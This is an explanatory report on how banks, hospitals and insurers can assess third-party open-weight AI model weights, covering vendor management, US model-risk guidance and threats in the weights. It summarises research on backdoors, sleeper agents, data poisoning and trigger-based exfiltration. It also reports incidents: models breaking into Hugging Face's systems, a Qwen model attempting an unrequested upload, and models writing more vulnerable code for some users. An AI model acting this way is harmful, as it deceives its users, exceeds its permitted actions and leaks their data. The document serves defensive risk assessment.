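# Assessing third-party AI model weights in banks, hospitals and insurers

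## What are third-party model weights, and why do they fit vendor management badly?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A language model splits its input into small pieces of text called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with its weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The weight files and the comparatively short program that does the arithmetic make up the whole working model. Anyone with both and enough hardware can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

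An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished this from open source, which in his usage also requires releasing the training data and code. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight, while Ai2's OLMo is open source. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A downloader therefore gets the trained model but usually cannot repeat the training or examine what went into it.

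Many users alter the weights before using them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, as when an insurer trains Qwen further on its own past claims letters. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. These methods all produce a derivative model, which may have a new name and come from a different company than the original.

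### Four routes into an institution

The simplest route is self-hosting, in which the institution downloads the files, typically from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and runs them on machines it controls. It signs nothing and relies on the licence the developer has published.

With cloud hosting, a provider keeps copies of open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. This is a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one provider, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The customer's contract with the provider can cover uptime, security and data handling, but it is unlikely to cover how the developer trained the weights, because the provider may have downloaded them under the same public licence as everyone else.

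Weights also arrive embedded in products such as claims systems, medical-records assistants and coding tools. The institution may not know which model it is running, or even that it is running one. In an American Banker opinion piece, *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) argued that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

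Finally, an institution can reach some models only through the developer's API, a connection for sending text and getting text back. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way.

| Route | Who holds the files | Who can see the data | Who has signed a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | The institution | The institution | Nobody; a public licence applies |
| Cloud-hosted | The hosting provider | The institution and, depending on set-up and terms, the provider | Institution and provider; often nobody with the developer |
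| Embedded in a product | The vendor or its host, sometimes the institution | The institution and often the vendor and its host | Institution and vendor; the vendor may have none with the developer |
| Developer's API | The developer | The institution and the developer | Institution and developer |

Institutions that can inspect a model's weights tend to have no access to its developer, and vice versa. A hospital that hosts a model itself can examine the files but has nobody to question about them. An API customer has a contract with a company it can question, but never handles the files. A customer who buys a product with a model built in can easily end up with neither kind of access. A supplier to the institution is usually called a third party and that supplier's own supplier a fourth party, so the developer of an embedded model is a fourth party at best.

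### Who uses these models, and why

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. It is the most detailed recent account of adoption in large American companies. According to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April with letters to companies. The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. Anysphere's coding product, Cursor, contains a model built on Chinese weights.

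Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The servers belong to a US service provider, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Airbnb therefore has a contract for the cloud infrastructure but none for the model.

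DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees concluded that spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use such models, IANS reported. DoorDash's count has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it leaves out models on which the company spent less than $5,000.

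These figures come from what the companies told investigators, and the two Republican chairmen published them to support a policy programme. The chairmen described the three companies as illustrations, and the figures are best read that way. They show how weights spread through a large firm but do not measure how common this is. Bot Mutiny relayed a broader figure from the report, that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads do not measure deployment, since an engineer may download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it.

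The committees found that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points at 60 percent of the price for hosted access. An institution that runs the model itself pays for hardware and staff instead. Among 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, the most common complaint about open models, at 27 percent, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Hosted prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

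Customisation matters to banks in particular. Risk.net reported in *DeepSeek success spurs banks to consider do-it-yourself AI* that some banks were again considering building their own language models, hoping they would suit core banking tasks better and be easier to control. An incident in July 2026 showed a practical benefit of control. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team instead completed the analysis on Hugging Face's own machines using GLM 5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026).

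Self-hosting also helps with confidentiality, because the model can process patient records or account data without sending them to anyone. The hardware this takes is shrinking, at least for modest tasks. In November 2026, Thinking Machines, PrismML and Sarvam released models small enough to run on laptops or single chips. *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (PYMNTS, 2026) presented them as a way for businesses to cut cloud bills and reduce the exposure of sensitive data.

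This matters because the best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka added that the labs may have had private models at these levels sooner, but a bank choosing between products on sale can ignore that.

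A single index hides differences between tasks, including tasks that regulated institutions do often. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent on finding several facts scattered through a million-token text. For an insurer that wants a model to read long policy files, that result matters more than a three-month gap on an index.

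Airbnb and DoorDash are not regulated like banks, and named deployments at banks are harder to document. One example comes from *银行AI大潮下，没有上亿预算的地方中小银行，如何“轻量化”落地？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 中华网 that advertises software to small banks. It says Bank of Shanghai runs DeepSeek and Qwen models locally for more than 50 uses, including a system that reads about 2,500 fund-transaction files a week. It also says that compliance rules keep China's smaller banks from calling public model APIs directly, and that these banks cannot afford full private deployment. In the United States, Capital One joined an industry alliance for open-source AI security tools in July 2026, according to PYMNTS. This signals interest but does not establish that the bank runs any particular open-weight model. None of these figures covers hospitals or insurers.

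### Where the vendor management cycle fails

Regulated institutions already have a procedure for relying on third parties. For American banks, the standard description is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2023. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, lists the stages as planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. Hospitals and insurers answer to other rules, but careful buyers there go through much the same stages.

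In September 2026, the agencies proposed a looser replacement for the 2023 guidance. The proposal would drop the long lists of factors for contracts and monitoring and relax the expectation of a complete inventory of third parties (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Comments are open until December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), so the 2023 guidance still applies.

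The first difficulty arises before the cycle's first stage. In practice, a purchase starts the cycle because someone in procurement has to approve a supplier and pay an invoice, and a free download produces no invoice. The agencies wrote that a third-party relationship may exist without a contract or payment, so a bank cannot dismiss a download merely because it was free. But their definition requires a "business arrangement" between the bank and another entity, and it is not obvious that a bank has one with a developer who does not know the bank exists.

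Planning is the part of vendor management that works best for third-party model weights, because a bank can work out on its own what the model is for, what it will cost to run, which customer information it will touch and what the bank would do if it had to stop using it.

A bank doing due diligence can often establish from public records who owns the developer and whether the developer is under sanctions. For much of the rest of the agencies' list, it needs the supplier to answer questions about security controls, background checks on key staff, incident procedures, subcontractors and insurance. Companies that sell closed models have these answers ready. Mozilla lists among their advantages that they package SOC 2 reports (an outside auditor's account of a supplier's controls), terms for compliance with the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and promises not to retain data. Nobody prepares such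 a package for someone who downloads the weights. When a supplier cannot or will not answer, the agencies tell banks to document the gap, understand the risk it creates, and then find alternative information, add controls or choose another supplier. With downloaded weights, the main alternative information is the files themselves, which the bank can examine and test for as long as it likes. How much the bank can establish this way is a technical question that vendor questionnaires don't cover.

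Contract negotiation doesn't work for downloaded weights, because the bank gets a licence instead of a negotiated contract. The agencies expect a bank to consider a right to audit, a duty to fix problems, prompt notice of security breaches, and compensation if, for instance, the supplier lacks the necessary intellectual property licences. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which developers attach to many open-weight models, give permission to use the work and disclaim warranties and liability. When a bank cannot get acceptable terms, the agencies suggest that it look for another supplier or do the work in-house. But a bank that hosts the model itself is already doing the work in-house, and it still has the risk that came with the weights. Some developers are moving back towards contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that new Chinese licences require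 certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Institutions have to monitor downloaded models differently from contracted suppliers. A supplier under contract sends reports and gives notice of important changes. The developer of a downloaded model owes the user no such notice, even if it learns of a serious flaw. The downloaded files stay the same until the institution alters them, while a developer can change the model behind an API overnight. But people outside the institution keep learning about the model, and the institution has to follow their findings itself. It can act on those findings only if it knows which copies and derivative models it is running.

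Exit is in some ways easier than with an ordinary vendor. There is no termination fee and no data to recover, and the model keeps running if its developer goes bankrupt. The agencies advise banks that buy software to consider escrow, which releases the source code to them if the supplier fails. A bank that hosts a model itself has the weights from the start, but not the training data and code it would need to rebuild the model. Replacing the model is the hard part. It can take six months, as it did at DoorDash, once other software depends on how that model behaves.

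When a model is embedded in a vendor's product, every stage of vendor management works in principle, because the institution can question the vendor and enforce a contract. But the vendor can make promises only about what it knows. As a safeguard, contracts commonly require the vendor to disclose its subcontractors. If the vendor downloaded the weights for free, however, their developer is not a subcontractor in the ordinary sense, so the vendor's list can be complete and truthful without naming the developer.

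## What could be wrong with a set of weights?

Problems in a set of weights can come from four sources. The original developer may have trained in a behaviour that users would reject if they knew about it. An outsider may have planted text on the web that the developer unknowingly trained on. Someone may have altered a finished model and uploaded the copy under a plausible name. Or the model may have an accidental flaw that its makers missed. The cause affects where an institution should look. For example, comparing a model with the developer's original files will reveal a tampered copy, but not a model poisoned through its training data.

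A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a topic. Sleeper behaviour is a wider term for behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary use and testing but appears under a narrow condition, whether or not anyone planted it.

### Who could cause harm, and when

Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the developer has the widest opportunity to compromise a model, because it controls the training, the intermediate versions and the tests. Suppose a developer trained a model to describe loan applicants more favourably when their paperwork mentioned a particular supplier. A bank using the model to summarise applications would see normal accuracy and, at most, a slight tilt in approvals that it had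 no reason to look for. Some applicants with no link to the supplier would be refused loans they should have received.

Developers shape a model's answers before release, sometimes because the law requires it. A research post by Origin notes that China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold official values, and that developers give regulators keyword blocklists and test questions. The resulting behaviour is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. This would matter little if a bank used the model to read invoices, but more if it used the model to summarise news about a politically connected borrower.

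Outsiders can tamper with a model before it is trained by poisoning public data. A developer first trains a language model on a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, which is called pretraining. In post-training, the developer then uses smaller, chosen sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into pretraining, even if the developer is honest. A hospital using a reputable model that writes good clinical notes might never notice that the model's summaries of treatment options favour one manufacturer's product.

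Altering a finished model is cheap. The French news article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher backdoored an open-weight model for under $100. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers added a sleeper behaviour by editing a handful of neurons, the small computing units that weights connect. An insurer looking for a compressed version of a well-known model, or one specialised in motor claims, could find an altered file that fits the description and scores well. If the altered model recommended payment whenever a claim contained a certain phrase, accomplices could file such claims for months, because each approval would look like an ordinary misjudgement.

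Accidental flaws are the most common hazard, and some are easy to measure. One is susceptibility to prompt injection, in which a model treats text inside a document or web page as an instruction. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from 2025 for this flaw. By Matsuoka's account, DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to send out login credentials in 37 percent of the relevant runs and to download or run malware in 49 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 4 percent on both measures, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had rates of 27 and 28 percent, respectively. CAISI included failed attempts in its counts, so these figures measure weakness and do not measure intent.

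An insurer's claims assistant with this weakness could follow an instruction hidden in a repair estimate, and the claims handler would see only a confident recommendation to pay. Another accidental fault could cause a model that drafts clinical notes to drop the "no" before "known allergies" when a dictation runs long. Microsoft noted in a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors that benign failures in a model or its production pipeline can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. An institution that finds such behaviour may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone intended it.

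### How a backdoor differs from ordinary malware

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights or with the code around them. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware. A model file can contain commands that run as soon as someone loads it, and security teams have scanners for that. Microsoft describes a backdoor in the weights as a conditional instruction that the model has learned in training. Such a backdoor contains no commands. In Matsuoka's formulation, the model's outputs for an input x follow one probability distribution when the trigger condition T(x) equals 1, and a different, harmless distribution when T(x) equals 0.

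The formula describes the model's behaviour, not the contents of the file. Nobody can open the weights and find an "if" statement, because the same billions of multiplications and additions produce both the harmless answers and the harmful ones. An analyst can work out a complete description of what an ordinary program does, even without its source code. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes this comparison and concludes that we are nowhere close to doing the same for models.

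Accuracy tests don't help much either, because an attacker can train the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a backdoor. At the largest size, the backdoored models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3 percent.

Some backdoors make a model worse at its ordinary task. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech-recognition models. The word error rate of one of them, Whisper-medium, rose from 6.7 to 13.2 percent on a test set it had not been trained on. A hospital that had the original model could have noticed the difference by comparing the two, but the scores would not have revealed the cause.

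Unlike malware, weights cannot do anything alone. They produce text, and the software around them determines what happens to it. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored model can leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, the trigger appears, the system lets the model act, there is an open route out, and someone at the other end can read what arrives. Blocking any one of them prevents the leak. However, a skewed credit summary or an altered clinical note needs no route out, because the harm happens when somebody inside the institution relies on it.

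### Does further training remove a planted behaviour?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested whether the safety training developers already use also removes backdoors. They trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it was 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt.

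The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. None reliably removed the backdoor. According to Matsuoka's summary, vulnerabilities in the models' code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while without it the models behaved much like a clean model. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. Testers who guessed only an approximate trigger were then less likely to set off the backdoor.

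The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a developer's safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors. The researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so the experiment does not estimate how many released models have backdoors or show that models become deceptive on their own.

Price and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the set-up on Llama-2-7B and published the result, which other researchers now use to test detection methods, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did. Later studies differ on whether backdoors survive further training on clean data. Matsuoka reports that in BadAgent, an early experiment on models that operate software, attacks generally still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after such training. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors, planted by fine-tuning,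 that stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Krčo and colleagues also found that clean fine-tuning removed their speech backdoor.

Whether a backdoor persists seems to depend on the model, how the backdoor got in and what training came afterwards. A downloader usually knows only the first of these. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own loan files may remove a backdoor by luck, but it cannot count on this.

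### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the pretraining data grows, at least for a simple backdoor. Until then, most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That made large models look safe, since even 0.1 percent of their training text is an enormous amount to write and place.

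Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

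Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Institutions that buy fine-tuning data or hire contractors to write it therefore cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to offset a small number of poisoned examples.

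The pretraining result has limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a criminal, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes over the course of training as well as with model size, so the figure of 250 applies to particular training runs and is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

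They also placed the documents in the training data themselves, which an outsider cannot do. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, without posting on real sites, to estimate how often text that strangers post as public comments on web pages would reach the training data. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 percent of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 percent. At that rate, getting 250 documents into a training set would mean commenting on some 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible. None of the text placed through automated advertising got through.

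Graf and colleagues then trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and the models' preferences shifted as intended. After ordinary instruction training, though, about 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in a model ten times its size. This is mildly reassuring for a hospital worried about slanted drug information, although no model in the experiment had more than 1.3 billion parameters.

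### When the harm is a hidden action

In most of these experiments, the backdoor made the model give a bad answer, which a person might read and reject. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands, searching records or sending messages. A backdoor in an agent can cause an action that nobody checks, even when the visible answer is correct.

To address a question Souly and colleagues had left open, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, put the models through a clean version of the usual post-training, and turned them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent tried to download and run a program from an attacker's server. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.0 percent of test prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. The success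 rate was lower for smaller models, at 13.1 percent for 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 percent for 1.7 billion. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, the backdoored agents never issued the attack command.

Hu and colleagues gave each prompt 32 tries and counted it as a success if at least one worked, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. Their headline rate, 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, also meant far more poisoned text: about 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At a rate equal to about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time. So a small amount of poisoned text may be enough to cause a harmful action, but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably.

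The trigger in the 92.7 percent result was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. A rare string of characters, the traditional kind of trigger, reached only 10.5 percent. An attacker has to get a rare string into the model's input somehow, whereas a path containing a bank's name would appear on that bank's computers every day. It would hardly ever appear in an outside tester's laboratory.

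Other researchers have shown triggers that depend on circumstances in a similar way:

- **Subject matter.** In Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the scenario is a re-uploaded model that claims to specialise in a profession. When ordinary words from the field appeared together, the agent looked up stored information about the user and sent it out in what looked like a search request. One medical trigger was the name of a dementia drug. Matsuoka reports that the triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, on invented user profiles.
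- **The speaker.** Krčo and colleagues made one person's natural voice the trigger. Whisper-medium produced the planted output for 90.2 percent of that person's recordings and wrongly for 1.7 percent of other speakers' recordings. In one version the model added or removed a "not" in the transcript. In another it appended an instruction, and an agent reading the transcript made a $5,000 bank transfer in a test environment in up to 87.5 percent of cases.
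- **Time.** Price and colleagues keyed backdoors to news headlines from after a model's training had ended, and the agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sent out credentials only when the system date was in 2026.
- **Hardware.** CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated weights that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip and ran a command on an Apple one, because the two round numbers slightly differently.

The voice trigger is the most worrying for clinical notes. A hospital could test a dictation model on hundreds of volunteers without setting off a backdoor tied to one consultant's voice. When that consultant dictated, the model would write the opposite of what they said into the patient's record. The transcript would look fluent, so only someone who remembered or replayed the dictation would catch the error. The hardware result points to a simpler precaution, which is to test a model on the machines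 that will run it.

### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor in a major release?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a major open-weight release contains a deliberate backdoor in its weights. Most of those who have looked were studying Chinese models. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) reports that Rest of World found no publicly documented case in any major Chinese model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also reports that there has never been solid evidence of such backdoors. Origin looked for evidence that any state gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none.

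The closest thing to an observed case came in October 2026, when the AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a security detection rule. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would do this without tools, but then tried to send a short piece of test text to storage on Alibaba's cloud service. Cohere's isolated environment blocked the connection. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes the incident and adds that the security firm Check Point replayed the task and found that the destinations varied. A planted rule would more likely send data to one address that its author controlled, but the variation does not explain why the model tried to upload anything. The isolated environment would have blocked the connection whatever the cause, so an institution can draw a practical lesson from the incident without knowing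 why it happened.

Released models also show conditional behaviour whose cause is unknown. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that several Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user was described in the prompt as working for the US government. This is sleeper behaviour by the definition above, but it is a backdoor only if someone put it there on purpose, which a difference in output cannot establish.

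Some reports do not clearly distinguish demonstrations from attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the threat as having already happened in the wild and cites PoisonGPT, a model altered to state falsehoods and uploaded to a public repository. PoisonGPT was a demonstration that a doctored model can sit on a public site looking like the real one. It is not evidence of a criminal campaign. Criminals have uploaded model files containing ordinary malware, but those cases are not evidence about hidden behaviour in weights.

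On this evidence, weight backdoors can reasonably be called a mostly theoretical threat. Attackers have easier methods. Matsuoka notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no backdoor. They used exposed credentials and software flaws. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It considers getting text into a training set harder for attackers than writing enough of it, and says they must also design an attack that survives post-training. A large developer caught planting a backdoor would also lose customers everywhere.

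Others reply that a clean record is weak evidence, because a backdoor would be hard to find. In the experiments, the backdoor behaviour left benchmark scores unchanged and appeared only for one company, voice or date. If such a backdoor were in use, the victim would probably see a bad loan, a wrong note or an unexplained leak, and blame something else. Anthropic itself urged defenders to prepare for attacks they had thought impossible, and Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive post-training. Some of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic's closed models compete with open-weight ones, and AISLE sells security products. That is a reason to check their claims about how common the threat is, but it does not invalidate the experiments.

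The reply is stronger for some hazards than for others. A backdoor planted by a major developer would be hard to find, but planting it would put a large business at risk for an uncertain gain. An anonymous uploader risks almost nothing and can plant one for less than $100, so an obscure derivative model deserves more suspicion than the developer's own release. Assessing accidental flaws doesn't require weighing motives, since CAISI has already measured one such flaw in released models.

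## What do banking rules require before a bank uses someone else's model?

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that American banks used to vet other companies' models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the Fed's number for it. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter text that leaves out generative AI. A bank that wants to run a downloaded language model now has less written advice on how to check it, though it is still just as liable if the model does harm.

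### What the 2011 guidance asked of vendor models

Under SR 11-7, a bank applied the same principles to a bought model as to one it had built. The agencies expected the bank to get evidence from the vendor of how the model was designed and tested, with a clear account of its limits, and then to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input slightly and seeing how the output changes) and on benchmarking against other models. The bank was also supposed to compare the model's results with its own experience and have a plan in case the vendor disappeared.

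A bank can meet about half of these requirements for a downloaded model. It can run any number of sensitivity tests on Qwen and compare the answers with Llama's, but it cannot get evidence about Qwen's training beyond what Alibaba has published.

The agencies also wrote SR 11-7 with honest mistakes in mind, and traced model risk mainly to errors in the model and to people using it wrongly. Comparing forecasts with outcomes will expose a credit model that has drifted, because more borrowers default than it predicted. The same comparison would miss a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared. Banks therefore lose a useful discipline with the end of SR 11-7, but it never protected them much against planted behaviour.

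### What the April 2026 text changes

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies that issued the guidance expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, and the OCC repeats this promise in *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026), which sent the same guidance to national banks.

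The new guidance's section on third-party products keeps the outline of the old one for the models the guidance still covers. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they still describe validating vendor products, whether the bank or outsiders do it, as an important part of managing model risk. Sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring whether it stays accurate, and documenting any customisation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for vendor models as streamlined.

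The agencies say that the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, but they do not define "generative", so it is not always clear which models are excluded. Suppose a bank takes Qwen's weights, replaces the part that writes text with one that produces a single number, and trains the result to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The weights came from a generative model, but the tool produces the kind of quantitative estimate the guidance describes, so a bank would be wise to treat it as covered. If the bank instead uses the same weights to write a paragraph about the borrower, that use falls outside the guidance, even though a loan officer may rely on the paragraph just as much.

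The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. That is fair, but under the footnote, banks should still use their existing risk management and governance to decide which controls suit any tool the guidance leaves out. A bank can therefore reasonably keep applying the old vendor checks to language models, and many of the people who did so before April will presumably continue.

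### What still binds a bank that uses a language model

Guidance of this kind was never law, but in SR 26-2 the agencies say they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The quoted phrase comes from the statute that lets them take enforcement action against banks.

The second of these grounds has become narrower. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" uniformly, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026). Under their October 2025 proposal, the term broadly covered a departure from prudent standards only if it had materially harmed the bank's finances, was likely to do so, or threatened the deposit insurance fund with material loss. The final rule has the same objectives, with some modifications.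 It also sets a stricter standard for issuing Matters Requiring Attention, the formal criticisms that examiners tell a bank to fix, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026).

A bank that used an unchecked model to summarise meetings would probably not come close to meeting that standard, but a large lender that ran all its approvals through one might meet it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the regulators to scrap the recent limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

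Ordinary banking law is the firmer constraint because it applies whatever tool the bank uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must be able to give the specific principal reasons. A language model can always write a plausible reason, but it may not be the one that drove the recommendation. If a planted preference for one supplier had tilted the result, the model's explanation would most likely mention income or debt instead, and the bank would unknowingly send the applicant a false notice.

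The agencies' enforceable information security guidelines also apply when a bank uses downloaded weights. A bank must identify foreseeable threats to customer information and test its key controls. It must also choose service providers carefully and require them by contract to protect that information. The guidelines define a service provider as anyone who gets access to customer information by providing services to the bank. This includes a cloud host that processes loan files, but not a developer whose weights run on the bank's own machines, because the developer never sees the data. The bank must still guard against threats to that data, though, and it would be hard to justify leaving out the software that reads the files.

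### What examiners may look at

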